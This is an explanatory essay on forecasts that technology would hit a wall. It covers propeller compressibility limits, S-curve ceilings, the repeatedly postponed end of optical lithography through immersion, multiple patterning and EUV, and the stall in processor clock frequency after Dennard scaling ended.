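# Predicted technology limits: why some fell and others held

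## What is a predicted technology wall, and when has one fallen?

A predicted technology wall is a claim that progress on some measure of a technology will stop or slow sharply at a certain level. Engineers, company planners and outside forecasters have made such claims about ships, aircraft, microchips and many other technologies. Some came true. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, recounts that Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it packed too much heat into too small a space, and that clock frequencies have risen only slowly since. Others failed repeatedly. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts had been predicting the end of optical lithography (printing circuits on silicon with light) since 1977, while the method kept dominating its industry. People now make similar claims about artificial intelligence,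 with training data, pretraining and computing power as the suspected limits.

A prediction of a technology limit can be checked only if it names a measure, such as miles per hour or the width of the finest line a machine can print. It must also give the level at which that measure will stall and the date by which it will get there. Finally, it needs a reason, which is the only part people can examine before the date arrives. Many predictions omit at least one of these. For example, "Propellers are reaching their limit" has no level or date, so no later event could prove it wrong.

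A barrier that nobody forecast is not a predicted wall, even if it is real. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, gives the example of controlled fusion. Because the hydrogen bomb followed the fission bomb so quickly, most scientists at first expected a fusion reactor to be not much harder to build than a fission reactor. They learned through further research that instabilities in hot plasma stood in the way. A tally of predicted walls therefore includes only limits that somebody forecast, whether or not those limits were real.

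The outcomes depend on a distinction between method and function. A method is a particular way of doing a job, such as printing circuits with visible light. The function is the job itself, such as putting smaller circuits on silicon, by whatever method. A predicted wall can then end up in one of four states:

- Extended: the same method went past the predicted level, so the estimate was wrong. Optical lithography is the standard case.
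- Bypassed: the method's limit was real, but another method carried the function further.
- Held: the measure in the forecast stopped at or near the predicted level, as clock frequency did.
- Not yet reached: practice is still short of the level, so there is no verdict. In 2014 Markov put the floor for a chip's supply voltage at around 200 millivolts, about a fifth of what chips then used.

A predicted limit that has held so far may still fall. In 1987 Ayres wrote that chess computers were clearly weaker than the best human players, that their progress had slowed, and that people had stopped predicting when they would catch up. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

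### The propeller near the speed of sound

A propeller blade is a small rotating wing, and its tip moves faster than the aircraft because it travels round as well as forward. The two speeds combine like the sides of a right triangle:

tip speed = √(V² + (πDn)²)

Here V is the aircraft's forward speed, D the propeller's diameter and n the number of turns per unit of time. The tip of a 16-foot propeller covers about 50 feet in each turn, so at 1,000 turns a minute it moves at roughly 570 miles per hour when the aircraft is standing still. When the aircraft flies at 400 miles per hour, the tip moves at about 700, close to the speed of sound at 20,000 feet. Time magazine reported that the B-29, the large American bomber of the Second World War, had 16-foot propellers geared down to a third of the engines' speed to keep the tips from getting this close to the speed of sound.

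Air speeds up as it passes over the curved surface of a propeller blade, and a shock wave forms wherever the local flow exceeds the local speed of sound. Lift then drops abruptly, and drag climbs steeply because the shock turns energy into heat and the flow breaks away from the surface. Thinner blades and gentler loading delay these compressibility effects to higher speeds, but only up to a limit. In *Propeller-Design Problems of High-Speed Airplanes*, Dickinson calculated that limit for an ideal blade with zero thickness and perfectly even pressure across its width, and then for a practical blade with some thickness. Some existing blade sections already came very close to the practical limit.

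Dickinson was writing for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, when aircraft had begun to exceed 400 miles per hour and designers were working on faster ones. The paper's conclusion has most of the parts of a predicted wall. It concerns propeller efficiency, the share of engine power that becomes useful thrust power. Dickinson wrote that, because of compressibility, efficiencies much above 40 percent did not appear possible beyond 500 miles per hour at 20,000 feet. The paper gave no date, though the aircraft being designed at the time implied a near one.

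Dickinson knew of no reliable test of a propeller at such forward speeds. The forecast combined measurements on blade sections, mostly from wind tunnels, into a calculation for a whole propeller. In his 1980 book on the origins of the turbojet, the historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomalies" for limits that engineers infer from science before the method has failed in practice. Henderson summarises Constant's main case as aerospace engineers using fundamental physics to predict the limits of the piston engine. The propeller is not quite a pure example, since airmen had known about the trouble at the tips for some time, but nobody had seen how bad it would get at 500 miles per hour.

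Dickinson urged research on jet propulsion, among other subjects, and suggested that it might take the aircraft of the day to around 550 miles per hour. Buckingham had earlier studied the question for the US Army's air service in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*. Using data on air from 1919, he calculated that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power. The machinery would also be heavier and more complicated. He concluded that a simple jet could not compete at any flying speed then in prospect.

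Both calculations could be correct because they concern different speeds. Buckingham's figures showed the jet's disadvantage shrinking as speed increased. He also assumed that a motor would drive a piston compressor, because the turbine-driven boosters he knew of compressed the air too little. The engines that Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany later built used a turbine in the exhaust to drive a rotary compressor. *Aerospace Propulsion* (2015) dates Whittle's patent to 1930, the first jet aircraft to 1939, and Chuck Yeager's rocket-powered flight through the sound barrier to 1947. By then, according to NASA, jets were beginning to replace propeller-driven warplanes.

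The wall fell for flight in general, because jets and rockets bypassed the propeller's limit. It held for propeller aircraft, at least as a rough limit, since no propeller-driven aircraft that flies faster than sound has ever gone into service. Dickinson's own number is harder to judge because it concerned efficiency, not top speed, and turbine-driven propeller aircraft such as the Soviet Tu-95 bomber did later fly faster than 500 miles per hour.

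Jet engines have not removed the speed of sound as a limit on passenger travel, if the measure is the speed at which an airline can cover its costs. Ayres reported that Concorde, the supersonic airliner, used several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its slower rivals and ran at a loss despite premium fares and large subsidies for building it. Its operators retired it in 2003, and nothing has replaced it.

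### The S-curve and its ceiling

Constant's engineers worked out a limit for one kind of engine. In the 1980s several writers on innovation argued that people could do the same for technologies in general, and their main tool was the S-curve. Plot a technology's performance against the effort that has gone into it, or against time, and the line often looks like a stretched letter S. Progress is slow while people are still finding out what works. It speeds up once the industry settles on a dominant design, the basic layout that most producers adopt, and it flattens as that design runs out of room. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

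P(E) = L / (1 + e^(−k(E − E₀)))

P is performance, E is cumulative effort, k sets the steepness, E₀ is the effort at the halfway point and L is the ceiling. Forecasters want to know L, but they can't determine it from early data. While E is far below E₀, the formula is almost exactly L·e^(−kE₀)·e^(kE), which is exponential growth. A technology with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can therefore show the same early growth as one with a low ceiling and an early midpoint. Forecasters can estimate the ceiling from the curve only after it starts to bend, so any earlier estimate has to come from other evidence.

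Richard Foster looked for the limit in physics. His 1986 book, as Henderson reports it, gives the example of the sailing ship. However much designers refine it, how efficiently sails can turn wind into motion limits the ship's speed. Devendra Sahal, writing in 1985, attributed the limit more to how designs grow than to laws of nature. He argued that designs develop by changing scale or adding complexity, and that past some point a design breaks down because it has become too large, too small or too complicated. Both men believed that the technology itself fixed the limit and that a forecaster could find it there.

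Ayres described a similar pattern in terms of breakthroughs and barriers. A breakthrough opens new possibilities, and research brings large gains at first, then smaller ones until the next barrier. He complained that good data were scarce and relied on a 1962 study of oil refining. The first process for "cracking" heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. The new processes of 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million to introduce, and improved performance over their predecessors by about 22, 35 and 25 percent. After 1942 there was no further improvement on that measure. Costs rose long before the gains stopped, which fits the S-curve, but a refiner in 1936 could not have predicted from these figures where the gains would stop.

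Henderson thought the whole project was mistaken, though she accepted that S-curves describe many industries well in hindsight. She objected that a ceiling "from physics" is a physical law plus numbers that people put into it, and those numbers depend on assumptions about components, supporting technologies and what users can cope with. After years of small improvements, people in an industry stop noticing these assumptions and mistake current performance for an absolute limit. Her detailed evidence comes only from lithography, so it can show that such derivations go wrong but not how often.

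### Four candidate markers

What could a forecaster look at beforehand to judge which way a wall will go? There are four main candidates.

A predicted limit can apply to one method or to the function itself, and if it applies only to the method, another method may get around it. Markov makes a related distinction in computing between engineering obstacles, which limit specific technologies and choices, and fundamental limits, which come from things like the available energy and the properties of space. In aviation, shock waves on the blades limit propellers, but any aircraft needs extra power near the speed of sound, whatever its engine.

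Another is the number of alternative pathways, meaning separate ways to improve the measure. A propeller designer could change the blade's width, thickness, pitch and cross-section, as well as the propeller's diameter and speed of rotation. A forecaster could count these as six pathways or as one, since all six were remedies for the same shock wave.

The third is economic incentive, or how much someone stands to gain by getting past the level. Ayres illustrates this with steelmaking. Turning pig iron into steel in bulk takes a temperature above about 1,540°C. When furnaces reached 1,300°C, another 50 degrees was worth little, because it made nothing new possible. Going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth an enormous amount, and several inventors, including Henry Bessemer, pursued it. Incentive can also work against a technology. Henderson cites research on disk drives in which a firm that believed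 in a limit moved money to competing technologies, which helped make the prediction come true.

The last candidate is how many of the forecaster's assumptions must hold for the predicted level to be right. Dickinson openly based the 40 percent figure on the assumption that blades would not become radically thinner, reasoning that fast propellers had to be large and bore heavy loads, and warned readers not to treat the result as infallible until better data came in. Buckingham also listed his assumptions, but the most important one, the flying speeds "now in prospect", is easy to miss.

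### Terms for the AI cases

A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, often many billions of internal numbers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. In reinforcement-learning training, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards successful answers or actions to make them more likely. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. One common form is error = E_min + A·C^(−α), where C is training compute, E_min is the error that no amount of compute removes, and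 A and α are constants that researchers fit to already trained models. If α were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11 percent. A model's prediction error can improve a great deal while its success at useful tasks barely changes, or the reverse.

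## Why did the predicted end of optical lithography keep failing to arrive?

Chipmakers build a circuit in layers and use lithography to draw the pattern for each one. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical (the resist) and project light onto it through a template (the mask). Developing removes the exposed resist, and the remaining pattern guides the next step, such as depositing metal. According to Henderson, a chip of the early 1990s could need twenty rounds of this. The machine that positions the mask and projects its image is called an aligner, and engineers judge it mainly by the narrowest line it can print. That width fell from 10–15 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) in the late 1960s to well below 1 µm by the early 1990s. The price of a machine rose from a few thousand dollars to two or three million.

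Henderson studied the companies that built these machines, gathering the costs and sales of every aligner project from 1962, when work on the first commercial product began, to 1986. She also interviewed more than a hundred people, including the senior design engineer of each project where she could. One of her graphs compares the finest line that experts said light could ever print with the finest line that aligners were printing. The experts kept lowering their figure because the machines kept reaching it. In 1982 one trade magazine ran the headline "X-Ray Lithography: Optical's Heir", and a year later another described "the stubborn refusal of conventional ultraviolet lithography to die".

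*The Future of Manufacturing with Optical Microlithography*, in Optics and Photonics News, attributes the early predictions that optical lithography would end at about 1 µm partly to people promoting rival technologies and partly to others who underestimated the toolmakers. But the predictions also rested on a calculation that anyone could check.

### The late-1970s calculation

Light spreads out when it passes through a small opening, so no lens can focus it to a perfect point. (The same effect, diffraction, limits microscopes.) For an aligner, engineers express the limit with the Rayleigh criterion:

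resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

Resolution here means the smallest feature the machine can print, so a lower number is better. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The last term, k1, covers everything else that affects the image, including the resist's chemistry and how well the chipmaker controls the process.

In 1977 experts put the aperture at 0.167 and k1 at 1. Aligners of the day used violet light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres (0.436 µm), which gives 0.436 / 0.167, or 2.6 µm. The experts thought wavelengths much below 240 nanometres would be too hard to use, so they predicted that optical lithography would end at 0.240 / 0.167, or 1.44 µm. They expected machines using X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, to replace it by the end of the 1980s.

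Why not just build a bigger lens? Because a bigger lens has to be focused more precisely. The depth of focus is the distance above and below the wafer over which the image stays sharp, and it follows its own formula:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / NA²

With k2 at 0.5 and k1 at 1, dividing the second formula by the first gives a ratio of depth of focus to resolution of 0.5 / NA. The wavelength cancels out, so engineers could shorten it without hurting the ratio, but every increase in aperture made the ratio worse. Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, which required an aperture of no more than 0.167. The mirrors in existing machines could not easily go above 0.167 either, and this agreement probably made the number look more solid than it was.

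### Four assumptions and what became of them

From 1974 to 1980 the leading aligners used mirrors to scan the mask's image across the wafer. Mirror optics cope well with short wavelengths but are very hard to build with a larger aperture. Aligners with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that chipmakers would buy them in quantity. Forecasts extrapolated from the mirror design therefore applied only to a type of machine that was about to lose popularity.

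Experts also believed that lens-making was a mature science with little left to discover. In the early 1980s Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the lithography business and made advances in lens design that took their Western rivals years to match. Numerical apertures passed 0.4 by the end of the decade.

Larger apertures were useful only because chipmakers stopped needing a depth of focus three times the resolution. As the machines neared their supposed limit, chipmakers put more work into managing focus, and by the early 1990s the leading ones could work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution. Some of the later help came from outside lithography. In *Marching of the microlithography horses*, Lin (2007) revisits his 1987 forecast that lines of 0.18 µm were "not impossible", made when production machines printed lines of 0.75 µm. The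 forecast was bold for its time, but Lin judged it too pessimistic in retrospect because he had not anticipated chemical-mechanical polishing, which flattens the wafer between layers so that the image needs less depth of focus.

The fourth assumption was that k1 was 1, but its value depended on many poorly understood details of how chipmakers ran their factories. Better resists, tighter process control and finer alignment brought k1 down to about 0.8 in production and 0.5 in the laboratory. The table below recalculates the limit with the wavelength fixed at 240 nanometres.

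| Inputs | NA | k1 | Computed limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 µm |
| Larger glass lenses | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 µm |
| Depth of focus equal to resolution | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 µm |
| k1 achieved in production | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 µm |
| k1 achieved in the laboratory | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 µm |

The value in the last row is close to the 0.2 µm limit that experts were quoting when Henderson wrote in 1994. The limit had fallen to a sixth of its original value, although the shortest usable wavelength had not changed.

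Optical lithography passed the experts' limit without any change to the Rayleigh formula. In that formula, the numerical aperture of a lens working in air cannot exceed 1, and the process factor k1 cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. At a wavelength of 240 nanometres, those values give a resolution of 60 nanometres, 24 times finer than the experts' 1.44 µm. A forecaster who used them in 1977 would have been right for decades, but could not have helped a company decide what to buy in 1985. The experts wanted a limit close enough to plan around, so they based it on the practice of their own day.

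### The 1994 deadline

Henderson also reported that industry experts put the new limit at about 0.20 µm. She worked out that, at the then-current rate of progress, this implied that optical lithography would be replaced in leading-edge chips within three to four years, in 1997 or 1998. She distrusted this prediction, as she did the earlier ones, and its failure supports her view.

It did fail, as others had. Levi (1991), in *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X-Ray Lithography*, recalled that researchers had expected optics to run out at about 1 µm, and Tech Monitor's *Why Oxford Instruments is much nearer the day* mentions a later barrier at 0.5 µm. In 2007 speakers at the industry's main annual conference showed chips of the 45-nanometre generation already in production with ultraviolet light, according to Semiconductor Digest (2007), which added that people at the conference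 anticipated the demise of optics every year. (The industry had kept the word "optical" when it moved from violet to ultraviolet light.)

Shorter wavelengths contributed the least to optical lithography's progress in the two decades up to 2010, although experts in the late 1970s had considered them the only practical way forward. According to Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*, the wavelength shrank from 365 to 193 nanometres over those two decades, a 1.9-fold improvement. The numerical aperture grew 2.7-fold, from 0.5 to 1.35, and k1 fell 2.6-fold, from 0.7 to 0.27.

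Rothschild, who worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, also quotes an unnamed expert who wrote in 2002 that the 45-nanometre generation would need a new kind of lithography "without some invention that significantly changes the way optical lithography is practiced". Rothschild presents this as a failed forecast, but read literally it may have been correct, since an invention did arrive. The exception also made the forecast hard to get wrong, because anything that carried optics past 45 nanometres would have counted as the invention.

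The invention was immersion, which fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. Numerical aperture depends partly on the material in that gap and cannot exceed 1 in air. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 at 193 nanometres, which raises the ceiling to 1.44. Rothschild notes that engineers had considered this impractical until a few years earlier. *Over 40 years of ingenuity and perseverance*, a history published by ASML, the Dutch company that now dominates the market, dates the first immersion machine to 2003, the first one for volume production to 2006 and the aperture of 1.35 to 2007.

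Few people in the late 1990s would have picked immersion as the next step. From 1997 most of the effort went into shortening the wavelength again, to 157 nanometres. That ran into materials problems, above all the cost of growing crystals for the lenses, and Intel dropped it in May 2003, as Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* recounts. Once immersion in water worked, the obvious next step was a liquid with a higher refractive index. The best transparent candidates reached only about 1.65, and by late 2008 the industry had decided that the gain wasn't worth the money. Optical lithography therefore survived the failure of two of its most obvious next steps, but anyone who judged its future by either one would have concluded that it was finished.

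### The floor at 36 nanometres

The limit on k1 is a different kind of limit from the experts' 1.44 µm. When light passes through a mask of evenly spaced lines, it splits into separate beams, and the closer together the lines are, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens has to collect at least two beams, because their interference forms the pattern on the wafer. It can collect the most widely separated pair when the light arrives at a slant, so that one beam enters at one edge of the lens and its neighbour at the opposite edge. If the lines are any closer together, the second beam misses the lens and the wafer receives uniform light with no pattern. The smallest spacing works out to half the wavelength divided by NA. A line takes up half of each spacing, so the finest line is a quarter of the wavelength divided by NA, which means k1 can't go below 0.25.

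For 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, the resolution limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Machines in 2010 already reached 38 nanometres, using techniques such as slanted illumination and masks that no longer resemble the picture they produce. Markov describes software that shifts the edges of the mask's shapes until the blurred image matches the intended pattern.

The floor applies to a single exposure, and chipmakers found they could print part of a pattern, process the wafer, and then add the rest. In one version, they print lines at a spacing that a single exposure can achieve, deposit a thin film on the sides of each line, and then remove the line. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, so the pattern has twice as many lines in the same space. Rothschild reported an effective k1 of 0.15 with this technique, well under the floor.

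Multiple patterning costs time and precision. With two exposures, any misalignment between them shows up directly as uneven line widths, and every extra step lowers the number of wafers that a factory can finish. Rothschild expected the method to carry optics to 23 nanometres but thought it risky to assume that more rounds would take it further. He was too cautious about what was possible and right about the price. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* says that multiple patterning with deep ultraviolet light can reach the 7-nanometre generation and even the 5-nanometre one, but with as many as 34 patterning steps. (Names like "7-nanometre" have become labels for generations of chips and no longer give the width of anything on them.)

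### Why X-rays and electron beams lost

Poor resolution never held back optical lithography's rivals. In *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, Pease (2005) recalls that researchers used a focused electron beam to draw lines under 100 nanometres wide in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature in 1963. Companies began investing in electron-beam and X-ray lithography before 1970, and at least one was using electron beams in limited production by 1977.

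Electron beams are slow because they draw the pattern bit by bit, as a pen does, while light exposes a large area at once. Rothschild calculated that the best optical machines of 2010, which processed 200 wafers an hour, printed about 2 trillion picture elements a second. Traditional electron-beam tools took more than an hour per wafer, and newer designs might manage five to seven wafers an hour. Mapper, a Dutch firm that tried to speed up the process by running thousands of beams in parallel, went into liquidation in 2018, and ASML agreed to buy its intellectual property. Electron beams are still used where speed matters less, such as in making the masks for optical machines.

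X-rays can expose a large area at once, but there was no practical lens for the wavelengths engineers favoured, around 1 nanometre. Engineers instead held the mask a few tens of micrometres from the wafer and let it cast a shadow. Every feature on the mask therefore had to be as small as the feature on the chip, and had to sit on a membrane thin enough for X-rays to pass through. The patterns on optical masks were typically five times larger than those on the chip, so optical masks were much easier to make.

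Getting enough X-rays was also expensive. The only source that seemed clearly able to produce enough was a synchrotron, a ring in which magnets bend a beam of fast electrons to produce radiation. Levi reported that Japanese firms put the price of a ring at $20 million to $25 million. Each ring supplied about twenty exposure stations, so a chipmaker could not simply order one more station. IBM put the cost of its X-ray facility in East Fishkill, New York, at about $100 million, and according to Henderson, it spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography in all.

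IBM did get X-ray lithography working. Lesoine and Leavey (1998), in *IBM advanced lithography facility*, reported that the synchrotron ring was available about 99 percent of the time and that a technician new to synchrotrons learned to store a beam in it after about two weeks. On test memory arrays, about 99 percent of the bits worked, comparable to wafers that IBM had exposed with light. But the first two exposure machines handled only 4 wafers an hour, compared with 30 to 50 for an optical station in 1991. To print 100-nanometre lines, the mask had to sit 15 µm from the wafer, and specks of dirt on a wafer could be as tall as 30 µm and wreck the mask. A later machine was expected to be much faster, but after the facility had operated for more than five years, a stepper (an exposure machine that prints a wafer one section at a time) fit for manufacturing was still in the planning stage.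 Lesoine and Leavey nevertheless called X-ray lithography "the most likely successor" to optics.

The forecasts had made optical lithography harder to replace. When IBM and others started spending on X-ray lithography, the limit of optics looked fixed, and the first X-ray aligners were meant to print lines of 1 to 1.5 µm, where optics was supposed to stop. By the time those aligners existed, optical machines could print finer lines. In 1994 Henderson estimated that an X-ray machine would have to reach about 0.1 µm to replace them, and at that size the masks were much harder to make.

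*Limits of Lithography* (2001), a paper from Bell Labs, argues that every rival to optical lithography failed because the next small improvement in optics had always cost less than switching. Pease offered a rule of thumb that a new technology must be ten times better than the old one to displace it. The two explanations are compatible, but the one about cost has the advantage of predicting that the switch should come when the next improvement in optics costs more than the alternative.

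### The successor that arrived

One descendant of the X-ray programmes, now called extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, did reach the factories. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s (Hofman 2022, *Making EUV*). Today's machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors with many thin coatings can reflect light near this wavelength because each coating reflects a little and the reflections add up. Engineers could therefore shrink the image of a larger mask, as optical machines do, instead of using a shadow mask the same size as the printed pattern.

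The best EUV mirrors in 1991 reflected about 65 percent of the light, so a beam that bounced off ten of them would keep little more than 1 percent of its strength. A practical machine therefore needed an extremely powerful light source, which took much longer to develop than companies planned. In 2003 Intel expected to use EUV in 2009. ASML shipped a prototype in 2010, and volume production began in 2019 according to ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*, or at the beginning of 2020 according to its history page. Each delay gave chipmakers another reason to extend the use of 193-nanometre light.

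In 2005 Pease had called the pursuit of EUV irrational, and saw no prospect of anything displacing optical lithography in mainstream chips within ten years. His forecast was right, but the charge of irrationality now looks wrong, and so does the tenfold rule, at least if it refers to resolution. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter than that of the older light, but its mirrors allow a much smaller aperture than lenses in water. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, standard EUV machines print 13-nanometre features, less than three times finer than the 36-nanometre floor. That improvement was enough once the alternative was dozens of steps with the older light.

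Optical lithography machines printed features smaller than the predicted limits of 1.44, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 µm. The minimum feature size for a single exposure at 193 nanometres has held, but chipmakers got around it with multiple patterning and then with EUV.

EUV is harder to classify. Pease considered it a form of X-ray lithography, in which case the forecasters of 1977 named roughly the right successor, but expected it some thirty years too early and at line widths forty times too large. It could also be called optical lithography with a shorter wavelength, since it still projects a reduced image of a mask and obeys the Rayleigh formula, and by that definition optical lithography has never ended. "Bypassed" seems the fairer description, because chipmakers had to replace the light source, the lenses and the masks, and run the whole machine in a vacuum, which is the kind of break the forecasters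 had in mind.

Chipmakers also still buy deep ultraviolet machines. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML sold 17 EUV systems and 85 deep ultraviolet machines, including 45 immersion machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Chipmakers use EUV for the finest layers and deep ultraviolet for much of the rest.

EUV is going through the same sequence of improvements. The newest machines, sold as High NA, raise the aperture to 0.55 and print features of about 8 nanometres. Their single-exposure floor is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.55, or about 6 nanometres. In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship a high-volume logic chip made with these machines (Chen, 2026, *Intel qualifies High-NA EUV for Panther Lake*). TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had questioned whether they justified their price of about $400 million each, roughly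 double that of a standard EUV machine. It has now committed to using them from 2030, according to Reuters' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*.

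## Why did processor clock frequency stop rising, and who foresaw it?

A processor works in step with an electronic clock, and its clock frequency is the number of ticks per second. At 3 gigahertz (GHz) the clock ticks three billion times a second. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999) found that the frequency of Intel's processors had doubled with every generation of chips, about every two to three years. The doubling stopped around 2004. Chipmakers kept making smaller transistors (the switches that make up a chip) with lithography, but they could no longer use them to run the clock much faster, because the chips would have overheated.

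### Dennard scaling

A circuit uses power mainly when it switches. Each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the power this takes is

power = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the frequency. Each new generation traditionally shrank a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers reduce the voltage by the same factor, a result now called Dennard scaling.

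Capacitance is proportional to a transistor's area divided by the thickness of its insulating layer, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7 of its old value. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. The same circuit then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its old power. It also covers 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, running 43 percent faster, with no more heat to remove.

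This works only while the voltage falls. If the voltage stays constant, the circuit uses the same power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1) in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles.

Chipmakers never followed Dennard's rules closely. Intel held the voltage constant until its transistors reached 0.8 µm, according to Borkar, and the power of its chips climbed steeply during that period. The last column below uses the averages for past practice in *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which chipmakers and their suppliers used to coordinate their plans.

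| Change per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed | Past practice, as of 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2 |
| Power of the same circuit | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area of the same circuit | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Heat per square millimetre was already doubling with each generation while clock frequency was still rising. About half of that rise came from faster transistors. The rest came from pipelining, which divides the processing of each instruction into more and shorter steps, like stations on an assembly line, so that less has to happen in each clock cycle.

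### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should block current completely, but it doesn't. The electrons waiting on one side have a spread of energies because they are warm, and a few always have enough to get over the barrier. The number that do so falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher. For an ideal transistor, the change in threshold that alters this leakage tenfold is

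S = ln(10) × kT/q

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, so S is about 60 millivolts. Every 60 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten. Making the transistor smaller does not help, since its size does not appear in the formula. Real transistors do worse: Borkar assumed 80 millivolts at 30°C and 100 millivolts at 100°C, which is closer to the temperature of a working chip.

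The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold voltage, or the transistor switches slowly. To lower the supply without losing speed, engineers must lower the threshold too, which increases leakage. Borkar projected that a 15 percent cut in threshold per generation would multiply each transistor's leakage by five. A chip of fixed size would also hold more transistor width each generation, so its leakage power would rise about fivefold while its switching power stayed the same. At first this hardly mattered, because leakage had been a tiny share of total power.

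*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a talk on the 2001 roadmap, listed a threshold voltage of 190 millivolts for high-performance chips in 2001 and a target of 3 millivolts for 2016. In 2001, a transistor that was switched off passed about 1/90,000 of the current it passed when on. By 2016 it would have passed about 1/150, and a chip with billions of such transistors would have wasted an enormous amount of power through the ones that were off.

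Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) reports that supply voltage stopped falling at about 1 volt. It summarises an argument by Thomas Theis and Paul Solomon that only a transistor working on different physics could lower the voltage decisively. Researchers have built candidates, such as transistors that let electrons tunnel through a barrier instead of climbing over it, but no mainstream processor uses them. The limit comes from thermal physics, but it lies far above Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

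A second kind of leakage got much more attention at the time. The insulating layer under the gate had become only a few atoms thick, and electrons were tunnelling through it. The 1999 roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date up to 2003. (Kahng defined a red brick as a requirement with no known solution, or as something that takes billions of dollars of research.) Engineers solved the problem by switching to an insulator with a higher dielectric constant, which can be thicker without weakening the gate's control of the transistor. Intel launched chips with one in 2007. A new insulator could not remove the first kind of leakage, which comes from the electrons' thermal energy.

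### Borkar's projection

Borkar directed Intel's Circuit Research Laboratory, so he could use the company's own data. He projected what would happen if recent trends continued, with frequency doubling each generation, voltage falling 30 percent, chip area growing 25 percent, and capacitance per square millimetre rising by about a third. A leading processor used about 100 watts in 1999, and chips had passed the heat density of a kitchen hot plate several generations earlier. If the trends held, a leading processor would use about 2,000 watts in 2010, or about 10,000 watts if the voltage stopped falling. The projection left out leakage, which would have raised both figures.

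Borkar used the 2,000-watt figure to argue that the trends could not all continue, not to predict that anyone would sell such a processor. He concluded that supplying power and removing heat would become the main limits on performance. He thought a chip of 100 to 200 watts was a realistic target, which proved a good estimate. The fastest desktop processor that Intel sold at the end of 2004 was rated at 115 watts, and in 2007 the roadmap put the affordable maximum at about 200.

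He was less accurate about what chipmakers would give up. The article lists lower voltage, lower frequency and smaller chips as ways to cut power, and its conclusion recommends smaller chips and further voltage cuts. In practice, voltage could not keep falling, and chipmakers gave up raising frequency instead.

### The roadmap's forecast for frequency

More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition of the roadmap, and Kahng chaired the group responsible for chip design. Its table projected clock frequencies of 1.7 GHz in 2001, 4.0 GHz in 2004, 6.7 GHz in 2007, 11.5 GHz in 2010 (at the 45-nanometre generation) and 28.8 GHz in 2016. Markov notes that the industry expected roughly 10 GHz at 45 nanometres but got 3 to 4 GHz. Some predictions made in 2002 were higher, at 30 GHz by 2010 (Semiconductor Engineering, 2014).

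Kahng's group saw that clock frequency could not keep rising at its old pace. At the 180-nanometre generation, a clock period lasted about 32 switching delays of a simple reference circuit, and designers had cut this to 26 at 130 nanometres. The ITRS chapter of 2001 gives three reasons why they could not keep cutting it. A clean clock pulse cannot form in less than 6 to 8 delays, each extra pipeline step adds overhead, and basic operations such as adding two 64-bit numbers take about 14 to 16 delays. The group therefore assumed that the clock period would stop shrinking at 16 delays, and that the clock would then speed up only as fast as the transistors did.

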